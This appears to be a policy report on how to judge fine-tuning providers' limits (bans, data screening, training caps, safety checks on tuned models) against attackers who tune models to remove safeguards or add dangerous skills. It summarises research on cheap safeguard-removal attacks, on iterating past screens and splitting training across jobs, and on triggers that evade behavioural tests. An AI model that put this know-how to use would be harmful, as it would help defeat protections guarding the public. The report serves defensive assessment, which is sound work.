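Account bans are the least documented of the four limits. In 2024 OpenAI announced that it continuously ran automated safety tests on tuned models and monitored usage for compliance with its policies. In that announcement it did not explain how much misuse leads to a ban, how quickly it bans accounts, or whether it looks for the same person behind several accounts. Monitoring hinders an attacker only if it leads to action, and the announcement doesn't include enough information to estimate how often that happens.

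### Why an undocumented limit earns no credit

If the provider has not published a figure for what the service allows and nobody has measured one, the assumed budget stays at the starting budget. Guessing a figure would produce a smaller budget that no reviewer could check.

The Future of Life Institute comparison records that "safety mitigations are in place" for both Google's and Amazon's services. An assessor can learn little from such a general assurance, because it could describe a strict screen on every upload or a filter that catches only crude abuse, which would justify very different discounts. If Google or Amazon publishes more details elsewhere, the assessor should use those.

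Providers have a sensible reason to keep thresholds private. If OpenAI published the exact pass mark for each of its 13 safety categories, an attacker could aim to just pass. A secret limit may also work well, and an assessment that ignores it would then overestimate what an attacker can do.

An assessor can judge a limit even if the provider doesn't publish its threshold. The provider can show an outside assessor the detection rate, the false-positive rate and the models covered, under a confidentiality agreement. Independent researchers can also test a service without knowing its settings, and their results can support a discount where the provider has published nothing. Until such evidence is available, an assessor can give the limit no credit without assuming that it fails.

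Unlike outside assessors, the developer's own assessors can read the settings and logs. They may reasonably credit a limit that outsiders don't know about, provided they record the evidence for it and the models it covers. Without that record, the next assessor may credit the same limit after the company has loosened it, or for a new model it doesn't cover.

Publishing a limit lets the assessor test it, and any discount depends on the result. OpenAI's 50,000-example limit is precise and public, but it would allow far more data than an attacker needs to remove safeguards.

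### Not offering fine-tuning

The strictest limit a provider can set is to leave a model out of its fine-tuning service. The service then allows zero for every component of the attacker's budget, so no attack that requires training the model can go through it. More accounts, better disguised data and repeated attempts don't help an attacker who can't submit a job. The assessor also doesn't need to estimate a detection rate.

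The inventory should therefore include the gap between a provider's best model and the models it lets customers tune. OpenAI does not offer GPT-6 Astra for tuning in its public service, so an assessor can leave customer training through that service out of the attacker's budget without evaluating any filters. They should still test a helpful-only version, because an attacker may get past the model's refusals with prompts alone.

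The discount holds only if there is no other way to fine-tune the model. OpenAI's public guide leaves out GPT-5, but Microsoft fine-tunes it for invited customers. An assessor who looked only at OpenAI's service would have set the training budget for GPT-5 to zero, even though some organisations could train it. Assessors therefore need to check every company that hosts the model, along with any private arrangements the developer has made.

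Ending fine-tuning for a model restricts attackers less than never offering it, because customers can still use the versions they have already tuned. For GPT-4.1 after 6 January 2027, the assessor should therefore set the budget for new training through OpenAI to zero but assume that copies tuned before that date remain in use, including any whose safeguards were removed.

This limit also restricts honest customers, though OpenAI's explanation implies that they lose little, and less over time, because better models make tuning unnecessary. In Microsoft's announcement about GPT-4o, davevoutila wrote that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which suggests that many still found tuning useful. A provider that wants to let those customers tune a newer model has to rely on its other limits, starting with screening their data.

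## Judging what data screening takes off the budget

Data screening runs before any training, so it costs the provider little and is the first check a customer's file must pass. An assessor could reduce the data component of the attacker's budget if screening keeps out the data an attack needs, or count only the time and perhaps money it uses up if the attacker can get suitable data through after several tries.

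### How a screen reaches a decision

A screen uses a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, to estimate which kinds of harm each training example contains and how severe they are. Microsoft's general content filter, which checks prompts and answers once a model is in use, rates severity as safe, low, medium or high. By default, it blocks text rated medium or above. Microsoft hasn't published the level it uses for fine-tuning data.

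The provider must also decide how many bad examples a file may contain. Microsoft's documentation mentions only severity. But in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (RAI means "responsible AI"), Ayala (2025), a customer, quoted a rejection message that listed "violence (70)" and referred to line numbers in the file. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quoted a message that cited "too many examples" that broke OpenAI's policies. Both companies therefore seem to count offending examples, though neither has published how many it allows.

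OpenAI's guides describe data screening only for reinforcement fine-tuning, but the customer's rejected jobs in the thread were for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models. Customers normally tune these models with example answers, so OpenAI probably screens those answers too.

### What a free rejection costs an attacker

Microsoft doesn't charge for rejected files, or for training if the finished model fails its safety check. This is fair to honest customers, who may not know what was wrong with their data, but it also means that an attacker pays only for attempts that succeed and can learn something from the categories named when one fails.

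If the screen rejects each attempt with the same probability *r*, the attacker needs an average of 1 / (1 − *r*) attempts to get one through. The table uses a training fee of $50 and two hours of work to revise the data after each rejection. All the figures are invented.

| Share of attempts rejected | Average attempts needed | Fees if rejections are free | Fees if every attempt costs $50 | Hours spent on revisions |
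|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | $50 | $50 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | $50 | $500 | 18 |
| 99% | 100 | $50 | $5,000 | 198 |

If the provider doesn't charge for rejected attempts, even a screen that stops 99% of them adds nothing to the attacker's fees. But it adds about five weeks of full-time work, which would deter a casual abuser though not a funded group with months to spare. A 99% detection rate therefore doesn't justify cutting the assumed attacker budget by 99%.

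Real attempts aren't independent, so the averages are only a rough guide. An attacker who learns from rejections will need fewer tries, while one who keeps making small changes to plainly harmful data may never pass the screening. An assessor should ask the provider for the detection rate against attackers who adapt their data after each rejection, because the rate measured on a fixed set of bad files will usually be higher.

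Providers could hinder repeated attempts by charging for rejected files, giving less detail about rejections or counting them towards a ban. OpenAI's message in the forum thread didn't name a category, which gives attackers less information but also leaves honest customers unsure what to fix. Microsoft's documentation doesn't mention counting rejections. It states that Microsoft doesn't store training data in connection with the evaluations and keeps only the final verdict on whether the customer can deploy the model. That protects customers' privacy, but unless Microsoft keeps other records, its staff would have little information to help them identify someone who fails repeatedly.

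### What attacks have cost

Published prices for removing safeguards are low. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported that fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. In 2025 FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, reported removing safeguards from the strongest tunable OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models it tested, at about $50 and 1.5 to 4 hours per job. Stanford HAI's brief draws on the 2023 study, so it isn't separate evidence.

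The roughly 250-fold rise in price between the two findings doesn't measure how much screening improved, because the models were different and providers generally charge more to train stronger ones. Both prices are also trivial next to a seven-figure starting budget.

The two findings are stronger evidence against some screens than others. OpenAI already moderated training data in 2023, and as far as Qi and colleagues knew, their jobs didn't trigger it. Judging by the forum thread, OpenAI was probably still screening uploads when FAR.AI ran its tests. The Future of Life Institute recorded only that Google and Amazon, which hosts fine-tuning of Anthropic's model, had some mitigations in place. The 2025 result is therefore evidence against whatever protections those two services had, which may not have included data screening.

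Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publication and expected that it might add protections. The customer in the forum thread reported that the same file passed for GPT-3.5 but failed for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which suggests that OpenAI applied a stricter screen to its newer models. If so, the 2023 price is a poor guide to the screen on GPT-4.1. The 2025 finding is a better guide because it covers stronger models.

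OpenAI's fine-tuning service is also closing. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions and customers' tuned versions of them on 14 January 2027. The GPT-4.1 models had no end date in August. Someone who removed GPT-4.1's safeguards will therefore lose the altered model eight days after the service stops accepting new jobs, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity, which it offers in some cases.

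In April 2026, Microsoft began offering o4-mini training from more than 13 regions at lower per-token prices (Microsoft, 2026). Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own service, so their result isn't a direct test of Microsoft's screen. An assessor of a model on Microsoft's platform should ask for tests of that screen on that model.

### What the prices leave out

Both prices are training fees for jobs that worked. They exclude the time spent finding an approach, the jobs that failed and any accounts an attacker might lose. Qi and colleagues were experienced researchers with research credits from OpenAI, and unlike a criminal, they did not need to hide who they were.

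Suppose an attacker spends 200 hours on research, valued at $75 an hour, and pays for 20 unsuccessful training jobs at $50 each. These invented figures add up to $16,000, which is 320 times the $50 fee for one successful job. An assessor who treats $50 as the full cost would overestimate how many people could carry out the attack. But $16,000 is only 1.6% of a $1 million budget, so adding the missing costs would not exclude a well-funded attacker.

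The cost of research also falls after the first success. Later attackers can copy a published or leaked method until the provider changes its screen, so they may pay little more than the fine-tuning fee. An assessor who counts the research needed to evade a screen as a cost to attackers should therefore find out how quickly the provider updates the screen when a new method appears, and whether it tests the update.

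The cost of accounts is harder to estimate. An attacker who loses an account after every few rejections may need many of them, and since May 2026 a newcomer has been unable to open a suitable one at OpenAI. The cost of replacing an account depends on how the provider checks its customers, so an assessor should record it under account checks and not count it again as a benefit of screening.

### Harm that no single example contains

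A classifier that rates examples one at a time estimates only whether each one is harmful, but the provider needs to know how the model will behave after training on all of them. Small effects from individual examples add up when they push the model in the same direction.

Expense claims have a similar problem. A manager who approves each claim separately may find that every one is within the rules, while an auditor who looks at a year's claims together notices that one employee has been charging for the same trip every week. Checking each claim more strictly wouldn't reveal this.

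Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then sent it 330 harmful requests. GPT-4, acting as the judge, gave 31.8% of the answers the worst possible score for harmfulness. They suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may work against its refusals. A content filter would have little reason to reject most of this data. Stanford HAI's brief also reports a 2023 result in which GPT-3.5 Turbo lost its safeguards after training on data that moderation tools did not flag.

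The problem also affects newer models. In their own tests for a 2026 survey, Li and colleagues found that purely benign examples could still damage the safeguards of models trained to follow instructions.

The useful figure for an assessor is therefore the share of harmful jobs that screening detects, rather than the share of harmful text. A provider might have a classifier that recognises 99% of violent passages and still not know how many jobs would remove the model's safeguards. It can measure the detection rate for jobs only by training models on a range of files and testing them.

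Instead of rejecting files, the provider can also add its own safety examples to the customer's data. Qi and colleagues added examples of refusals to Alpaca. With 250 of them, the share of answers with the worst score fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, but 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%. Adding safety data also helped against deliberately harmful training data, but in every case the tuned model remained less safe than the original.

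### What a stricter screen costs honest customers

A provider could lower its severity threshold or allow fewer offending examples per file. Either change could raise the false-positive rate, and because attackers are rare, even a small rise can affect far more honest customers than attackers.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 jobs a year, of which 10 are malicious. A screen with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate stops 9 malicious jobs and rejects about 1,000 legitimate ones. A stricter setting with a 99% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate stops about one more malicious job and rejects about 4,000 more legitimate ones. The provider might accept those extra rejections to prevent a severe harm, but probably not to prevent rude language.

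Some honest customers need harmful text in their training data. Ayala's organisation was building a classifier, and its training data included the kind of content the classifier had to recognise. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to change the content filters on its deployed models, but the approval didn't cover the training screen, and Ayala wrote that removing the flagged examples wasn't a useful option. The available copy of the page shows no answer to the post. A screen that detects only violent passages can't distinguish data that teaches a model to recognise violence from data that teaches it to encourage violence.

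The customer in the OpenAI thread complained that the fine-tuning service rejected their file even though OpenAI's public moderation tool, at a very sensitive setting, had flagged nothing in it. The two checks evidently differ. OpenAI also gave a second possible reason for the rejection, that the file "attempts to create model outputs" that break its policies, so it may be judging the file's overall purpose as well as its individual examples. That could make the screen better at catching disguised attacks, but also harder for honest customers to understand. Each account comes from a single customer, so neither can establish a false-positive rate.

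Another customer in the thread complained that OpenAI could block a dataset a month after accepting it. If providers adjust their screens that often, an assessor should record the date of every detection rate and ask for a new one after each change.

### Scoring data by its effect on a model

Researchers have begun to score training data by how a model responds to it internally, which could catch harm that a content filter misses. *DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that a provider could run before training. It uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text.

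They first gave three small open-weight models 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and with a compliant answer. In each model, they recorded the hidden states in the three layers that most affected refusals. They then used the 16 strongest directions in the hidden states for refusals to define a "safe" region, and did the same with the compliant answers to define an "unsafe" one. The method compares the hidden state of each new training example with both regions:

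risk = (share of the hidden state in the unsafe region) − (share in the safe region)

The score runs from −1 to 1. DataShield averages it over the three models and removes the 20% of examples with the highest scores. In a second version, it keeps every example but excludes the riskiest 20% of answer fragments from training.

Wu and colleagues tested DataShield on four other open-weight models, training them on Alpaca and on Dolly, a similar collection written by people. Without filtering, the tuned models complied with about 48% of harmful requests, averaged over both datasets and two sets of test questions. Removing a random 20% of the data lowered this only to about 42%. DataShield lowered it to 15.1% by removing examples and to 14.9% by excluding fragments, with almost no loss of usefulness on ordinary tasks.

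The method also takes little compute. Scoring about 14,000 examples took 64 minutes, and the provider doesn't need to run the model it plans to tune. Using several scoring models seems important, because models often disagreed about which examples were risky. When two models each picked their riskiest fifth of Dolly, on average only 42% of the examples picked by either were picked by both.

These results don't yet justify lowering the assumed attacker budget. Wu and colleagues used ordinary datasets from which they had removed safety-related examples, and nobody tried to defeat the filter. DataShield also removes a fifth of every file, even a legitimate one, so it has no detection rate or false-positive rate. An attacker whose whole file is malicious keeps four-fifths of it. A provider could instead reject files above a fixed score, but it would need to test that version on both malicious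 and legitimate uploads.

DataShield's advantage over random removal was much smaller on a collection of programming examples, where average compliance was about 30% with DataShield and 40% with random removal, than on Alpaca or Dolly. Its improvement over rival filters was also smaller than the abstract suggests. Wu and colleagues claim reductions of 14.6% and 32.3% in the abstract, but DataShield beat the best rivals by 8.6 and 28.9 percentage points in their average results.

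Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one phase (before, during or after training) rarely worked against attacks from another. A provider that adopts a method like DataShield should therefore test it against the attacks its own customers could attempt.

### The discount for removing safeguards

If ten examples are enough to remove safeguards, a screen must let through fewer than ten suitable examples across all of an attacker's attempts. Findings from 2023 and 2025 show that researchers got enough through. Data screening therefore doesn't justify assuming a smaller budget of money, compute or data for an attacker with some skill and patience.

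A screen may still stop people who upload openly harmful text and give up after a rejection. That can reduce the estimated number of attackers, which matters for common harms such as harassment. But it shouldn't reduce the budget assumed for the most capable attacker, who can work on the problem for a few more weeks. The assessor should keep assuming that this attacker has a helpful-only model.

A provider could justify some reduction in the assumed attacker budget by paying outside testers to attack the current screen on the current model, letting them adapt after every rejection, and reporting how many hours they needed. If skilled testers failed after several months, a reduction would be reasonable for attackers with less time than that. The provider would have to repeat the test whenever the screen or the model changed.

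### The discount for adding capabilities

Adding a capability usually takes more data, and the data has to be about the subject. In principle, this makes the data easier to detect, because someone teaching a model to work with dangerous pathogens can't easily leave biology out of the examples. A classifier that looked for particular subjects might flag such a file even if no single example were harmful.

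None of the four categories in Microsoft's data screen covers laboratory methods or hacking, though the violence category might catch some text about weapons. The screen is therefore no reason to lower the assumed attacker budget for biology or cybersecurity. DataShield may not help much either. Its "unsafe" region comes from compliant answers to harmful requests, so it is designed to find data that weakens refusals. It could give a low score to training data that improves laboratory skills without affecting refusals.

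As Wallace and colleagues noted, ordinary science and security work can teach dangerous skills, so a strict filter on subject matter would reject many files from university laboratories and security companies. The provider could send those files to a human reviewer or accept them only from customers whose identity it has verified. How much screening takes off the attacker budget would then depend on the quality of the review or the identity check.

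In reinforcement fine-tuning, much of what the model learns depends on which answers the customer's grader rewards, so a screen that checks only the uploaded prompts covers only part of the job. Before lowering the assumed attacker budget at all because of screening on such a service, an assessor should ask whether the provider also examines graders and how often it has caught a harmful one.

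## Judging limits on training settings and job size

An attacker can get past data screening by making harmful data look harmless, but a cap on the amount of training applies to every job whatever the data contains, so the assessor has no detection rate to estimate. Because the cap also limits honest customers, the provider can't set it below what ordinary work needs. Whether a cap at that level would stop an attack depends mostly on what the attacker wants to change.

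### What each setting controls

Training proceeds in small updates. For each one, the program takes a batch of examples, works out which change to the weights would improve the model's answers to them, and moves the weights a short way in that direction. In supervised fine-tuning, the number of updates is:

updates = examples × passes over the data ÷ batch size

The learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights. Multiplying it by the number of updates gives a rough ceiling on the total change. The actual change is usually smaller because examples that push the weights in different directions partly cancel out.

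| Setting | Effect on the weights | What a cap achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | More examples mean more updates and more varied ones | Limits how much new material one job can teach |
| Passes over the data | Each pass adds updates without adding new material | Limits repetition |
| Learning rate | A higher rate makes each update larger | Slows the change, though more updates can make up for it |
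| Batch size | Larger batches mean fewer, steadier updates | Only a minimum batch size limits the number of updates |
| Number of jobs | Jobs that continue from one another add up | Limits the total only if the count covers the whole chain |
| Training method | Determines whether the model learns from example answers or from scores | Can remove a method from the attacker's options |

OpenAI lists passes over the data, batch size and a learning-rate multiplier in each job's record, and customers can leave all three on "auto". A cap on only one of these settings is a poor guide to how far a model can change. With three passes, 50 examples in batches of one produce 150 updates, while 50,000 examples in batches of 256 produce about 586, so a thousand times as much data gives only about four times as many updates.

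Microsoft limits each job to 2 billion tokens, counted as the tokens in the training file multiplied by the number of passes. This is a better measure because a customer can't get around the cap by making more passes over a smaller file.

### Why caps don't stop safeguard removal

A cap on training file size would stop the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo only if it were below the smallest size OpenAI accepts, which would stop ordinary fine-tuning too.

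The compute involved is also small. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TOKEN BUNCHER*, compared the GPU-hours needed to make a finished open-weight model harmful with the GPU-hours needed to train a comparable model without safeguards. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.

| Method | Size of the models | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning of a finished model | 3 to 8 billion weights | 1.00 to 1.83 |
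| Reinforcement fine-tuning of a finished model | 3 to 8 billion weights | 1.33 to 1.83 |
| Training a base model to follow instructions | 7 to 13 billion weights | 500 to 2,560 |

Feng and colleagues call the method in the last row training "from scratch", but it starts from a base model already trained on a large body of text. Its cost leaves out that earlier training, which they estimate cost roughly 270 to 1,400 times as much, although the figures come from different types of chip.

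At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the attacks cost less than $6 and the most expensive alternative costs about $7,700. That difference matters to a hobbyist but hardly to an attacker with $1 million. Someone attacking a closed model doesn't have the base model, so they can use only the first two methods. Closed models are probably much larger than these and need more compute for each update, but this is also true of honest customers' jobs, so a cap that leaves room for those jobs would leave room for the attack as well.

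Some evidence supports capping the learning rate. Feng and colleagues ran their supervised attacks at three learning rates and measured how often the tuned models gave unsafe answers to one set of harmful requests. Two Qwen models gave unsafe answers 30% to 33% of the time at the lowest rate, compared with 65% to 68% at the higher rates. A Ministral model gave unsafe answers 69% of the time at the lowest rate, about as often as at the higher rates. A cap may therefore halve unsafe answers from one model and have no effect on another, and an attacker could try to offset it with more passes over the training data or more jobs.

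Providers can also limit training to a small set of added weights, a common compute-saving technique called LoRA. In the same experiments, LoRA barely weakened the reinforcement attack on the larger Qwen model, which gave unsafe answers about 78% of the time with LoRA and 79% without it. Neither restriction justifies assuming that an attacker who wants to remove safeguards has less money, compute or data.

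### How a cap could stop capability addition

Adding a skill such as diagnosing failed laboratory experiments, unlike switching off refusals, requires training data that covers enough different situations for the model to handle cases it hasn't seen.

The instruction-training projects in Feng and colleagues' comparison used between 940,000 and 5 million examples. These projects taught broad abilities, so teaching one dangerous skill might take far fewer. Still, the smallest dataset would fill 19 files at OpenAI's limit of 50,000 examples for reinforcement fine-tuning.

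Reinforcement fine-tuning needs less data but can take a long time, because the model has to produce many answers for the grader to compare. In a log entry OpenAI published from a real job, a single update took about 12 minutes and used roughly 500 answers averaging 3,400 tokens each. At that pace, 1,000 updates would take eight and a half days. A difficult skill could need many more updates, because high-scoring answers are rare at first.

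A cap could stop an attacker from adding a capability, but only if the attack needs more training than the service allows in total. The assessor can find that total in the provider's terms, but the amount of training an attack needs is usually unknown. The gpt-oss study doesn't give that amount for other models.

The developer can estimate how much training an attacker would need by training its own model towards the dangerous skill and recording the test score as training continues. If the score is still well below the danger threshold when training reaches the cap, but crosses it before the full starting budget runs out, the assessor can reduce the assumed compute to the amount the service allows. If the score crosses the threshold before training reaches the cap, the cap doesn't justify reducing the assumed compute for that model.

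### Counting across jobs

OpenAI lets customers tune an already tuned model again, so a cap on one job doesn't limit an attacker's total training. It also saves usable copies of the model from the last three passes through the training data in each job, so a customer who trained for too long can go back to an earlier version.

Google also lets customers add training passes or new examples to a tuned model, according to Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models*. Google supports reinforcement fine-tuning after supervised fine-tuning, and repeated rounds of reinforcement fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison listed only supervised training for Google, so an assessor should treat that entry as out of date.

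Microsoft's published limits for its Azure OpenAI service, as of March 2026, are a good test of how much a per-job cap restrains an attacker. Microsoft lets a customer create up to 30 "resources" (containers for models and files) per region in each subscription, and allows 100 training jobs in each resource. The table converts these limits into fees at $25 per million tokens, OpenAI's 2024 price for GPT-4o training. Microsoft's own prices vary by model.

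| Limit counted over | Training tokens | Approximate fee |
|---|---|---|
| One job | 2 billion | $50,000 |
| One resource | 200 billion | $5 million |
| One subscription in one region | 6 trillion | $150 million |

An attacker with $1 million would run out of money after 20 full-size jobs, a fifth of the number a single resource allows. Each job is capped, but the total allowance is too large to limit the attacker in the gpt-oss study.

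Time may be a tighter constraint. Microsoft stops any job that runs for more than 720 hours (30 days). Jobs that build on one another have to run in sequence, so an attacker with a year could complete only about 12 jobs of the maximum length. Most jobs probably finish much sooner, so an assessor should ask the provider how long a full-size job takes.

Limits on the number of jobs per day also slow the attacker. In *Limit of fine tuned models*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers reported limits of 20 and 48 jobs a day. A customer in another thread, *Finetuning rate-limit lift?*, could run three jobs at once, each lasting about an hour. An attacker who ran one-hour jobs one at a time, 24 a day, could still complete more than 700 a month. These are customers' accounts, and the limits may have changed, but a daily limit of this kind would delay a patient attacker very little.

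To cap the total, a provider would have to add up the training along each chain of models, from the original to the latest version. It could then refuse any job that would take the chain over the limit. Providers already have much of the information they would need. OpenAI's job records, for example, include the organisation that owns the job, the model it started from and the number of tokens it processed.

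Counting by chain makes it harder to get around a limit with extra accounts than counting by customer does. A tuned model stays on the provider's servers, so each new account has to start from the original model, unless the provider lets customers move tuned models between accounts. Extra accounts would let the attacker try more approaches at once, but no single model would receive more training. The provider would also need to count jobs that train a fresh model on a tuned model's answers as part of the chain, since these can carry over some of what the earlier jobs taught.

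Counting by customer is harder because one customer can have many accounts. Microsoft applies its limits to each subscription rather than to the tenant, which represents the whole organisation, so an organisation with several subscriptions gets several allowances. Microsoft does add up a tenant's use across all its subscriptions and regions when it manages response times, so a similar count for training seems feasible.

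The number of training tokens only roughly measures how much fine-tuning changes a model, because a higher learning rate produces more change from the same data. The provider has both the original and the fine-tuned weights, so it could measure the difference. But a limit on that difference would also need testing, since removing safeguards may require only a small change.

### Defences that only delay harmful training

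A provider may be able to make a modest cap more effective by first making the model harder to retrain. Researchers have developed such defences for open-weight models. Some aim to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, while others try to make harmful training ruin its general ability.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six of these defences on four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They trained each defended model on harmful examples at three learning rates, making 72 defended runs, and trained undefended copies the same way. Each run made three passes over 9,000 examples. At 21 points during each run, they scored the model's harmfulness from 0 to 1 on 1,000 requests it hadn't trained on, and tested its general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

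All 72 defended models were more harmful after training than before. The increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520 and averaged 0.372. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

But the results were uneven. A defence called VAA kept harmfulness on the Zephyr model at or below 0.069 throughout, but the defended model started with a general ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary Zephyr, a loss few customers would accept. On Qwen3, harmful training cut the VAA-defended model's ability from 0.455 to 0.255, so the attacker would have ended up with a harmful but much less capable model.

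Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, with one harmful dataset, and didn't train beyond three passes. They can't rule out that the defence on Zephyr would also fail with longer training.

They argue that these defences can't be relied on for open-weight models because the developer has to choose a defence before release, and the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. On a hosted service, the provider controls the length of training, so a defence that only delays harmful behaviour might be enough if the provider stops training before that behaviour appears. This is an inference from experiments on open-weight models and has not been tested on a hosted service.

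For the combination to work, the cap would have to be high enough for honest customers and still below the point where the defence fails:

training honest customers need < cap on the whole chain < training that defeats the defence

The results suggest this gap may be narrow. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over the same range of training as in the undefended models. But one pass was 9,000 examples, whereas a small customer who makes three passes over 100 examples uses only 300. There may be room for a cap that serves small customers and excludes large ones.

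The experiments don't establish the minimum training an attacker would need. Zloczower and colleagues increased the learning rate gradually at the start of each run, on a schedule designed for all three passes, so an attack with a schedule designed for a shorter run might succeed sooner. A provider would have to find the minimum on its own model.

It could also use defences that are unavailable once the weights are public. Antibody, a method in their survey, changes how much each example counts during the customer's training, which requires control of the training process. Zloczower and colleagues didn't test Antibody in either form.

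### Reinforcement fine-tuning

Reinforcement fine-tuning needs a separate assessment because the model generates the answers itself, so an attacker doesn't have to find or write harmful ones. It can also work with few prompts. In *o4-mini Reinforcement Fine-tuning (RFT) Now Generally Available on Azure AI Foundry*, a Microsoft announcement, Muralidharan (2025) wrote that customers could get meaningful results from 100 samples. A cap on dataset size is therefore even less useful here than in supervised fine-tuning.

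The service also reduces some of the skill an attacker needs. Reinforcement learning is harder to run than supervised training, and OpenAI tells customers that they don't have to manage the infrastructure for it. Microsoft lets customers check that a grader works before they start a job. It accepts graders that customers write in code, and since April 2026 it has also let them use GPT-4.1 models as graders. The attacker still has to design a grader that rewards the right behaviour, which may be difficult for a complex skill.

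Reinforcement fine-tuning may also leave the attacker with a more useful model. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, it made three small open-weight models give unsafe answers to 73% to 84% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 65% to 71% for the best supervised attack on each model. The methods differed more in their effect on general ability. The larger Qwen model solved 89% of a set of maths problems both before the attacks and after reinforcement fine-tuning, but only 33% and 49% after the two supervised attacks that removed most of its safeguards.

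Feng and colleagues also tested hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, rewriting each question to state a malicious purpose. The same Qwen model's score rose from 15% to 65% after reinforcement fine-tuning, compared with 52% after the best supervised attack. The original model probably refused many of the questions, so much of the increase may come from knowledge it already had, although Feng and colleagues describe the increase as strengthening harmful capabilities. The result is good evidence that reinforcement fine-tuning removes safeguards while preserving ability, but weaker evidence that it adds new ability.

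An assessor shouldn't apply a discount based on tests of supervised fine-tuning to a service that also offers reinforcement fine-tuning. This matters most for GPT-5, which Microsoft lets invited customers tune with reinforcement fine-tuning.

Defences against supervised attacks may not work against reinforcement learning either. Feng and colleagues found that two older defences, RepNoise and CTRAP, lowered the rate of unsafe answers by only 6.4% on average when the attacker used reinforcement learning, while their own defence, TokenBuncher, lowered it by 52.4%. TokenBuncher trains the model to respond to harmful requests with very little variation, so there are almost no differences for the grader to reward. It also adds noise that degrades the model's answers if an attacker tries to force more variety.

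A provider could add TokenBuncher to a hosted model and update it later, but Zloczower and colleagues didn't include TokenBuncher in their tests of longer training. For attackers who begin with supervised fine-tuning, Feng and colleagues combined TokenBuncher with a second defence. Google allows that sequence of methods, so it would need protection against both methods.

Providers also need a different way to measure the size of a reinforcement job. Microsoft's cap counts the tokens in the training file, but most of the computing goes into the answers the model generates. In OpenAI's example, answers averaged 3,400 tokens, so a short prompt could use far more compute than its length suggests. Microsoft's $5,000 pause does count that computing, but it isn't a cap. An assessor should therefore leave the compute budget for reinforcement fine-tuning unchanged unless the provider limits total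 training time or spending across the whole chain of jobs.

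## Judging safety checks on the finished model

Data screening and training caps act before anyone knows how the tuned model will behave. A check on the finished model tests that behavior directly, so it could catch harm that came from many individually harmless examples. An assessor can use the check to justify assuming a smaller attacker budget only if it stops most harmful models, including those whose makers expected the test.

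### What OpenAI and Microsoft test

OpenAI sets a separate pass threshold for each of its 13 categories. Four cover violence, hate and threats, two cover sexual content (one specifically about minors), two cover self-harm, and one, "illicit", covers advice on committing illicit acts. OpenAI defines the other four, "advice", "propaganda", "sensitive" and "highly-sensitive", mainly by reference to its own policies, so an outsider can't tell exactly what they include.

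Microsoft checks the tuned model for the same four kinds of harm as in its data screen and blocks the model if the rate of harmful answers is too high. It uses the same approach to test its untuned models. According to Microsoft's transparency note on safety evaluations, the company tests customers' applications by having one GPT-4o model write adversarial prompts and another rate the risk in each answer from very low to high. If the fine-tuning check works the same way, an older model may be grading the answers of a tuned GPT-5, and it could miss harm in technical text it understands poorly. An assessor should ask Microsoft which model does the grading.

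None of the published categories names biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. The closest is OpenAI's "illicit" category, which the company illustrates with a phrase like "how to shoplift". OpenAI may well include weapons questions in that category or in "advice", but an outside assessor can't confirm it.

A suitable test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Microsoft includes in its public model leaderboards. It is a set of questions about cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical security, and a higher score means more dangerous knowledge. A provider could run it before and after tuning and investigate any large rise. Tuning by some honest biology customers would also raise the score, and a model that can answer test questions may not be able to guide someone through laboratory work. Even so, the benchmark would measure something that the published checks leave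 out.

The published checks test for harmful answers. A model that became much better at diagnosing failed experiments, but still refused openly harmful requests, would probably pass, so the checks give an assessor no reason to assume a smaller budget for adding capabilities.

OpenAI also saves usable earlier copies of the model from each job. Its guide describes a check on the "resulting model" but doesn't mention separate checks on each copy, so an assessor should find out whether OpenAI tests all of them.

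The check can also fail honest customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer was training GPT-4.1 mini to write data analysis plans. The tuned model failed the check, so the customer reran an earlier job that had passed, using the same data and settings, and that failed too. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem. One complaint can't establish a false-positive rate, but it suggests that the check's behaviour can change over time, so any measurement of it needs a date.

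### Behaviour that appears only under certain conditions

A standard test sends the model a list of harmful requests and counts how often it complies. This works if the model misbehaves whenever someone asks. But fine-tuning can teach a model to misbehave only when a prompt meets a particular condition, and that model passes if no prompt in the test meets the condition.

Adding more prompts helps less than one might expect. If a fraction *f* of ordinary prompts meets the condition, the chance that a test of *n* randomly chosen prompts includes at least one of them is:

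1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If one prompt in 10,000 meets the condition, a test of 330 prompts has about a 3% chance of including one that does. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 prompts. An attacker can choose a condition that almost no ordinary prompt would meet, so the provider can't solve the problem by adding more prompts to the test.

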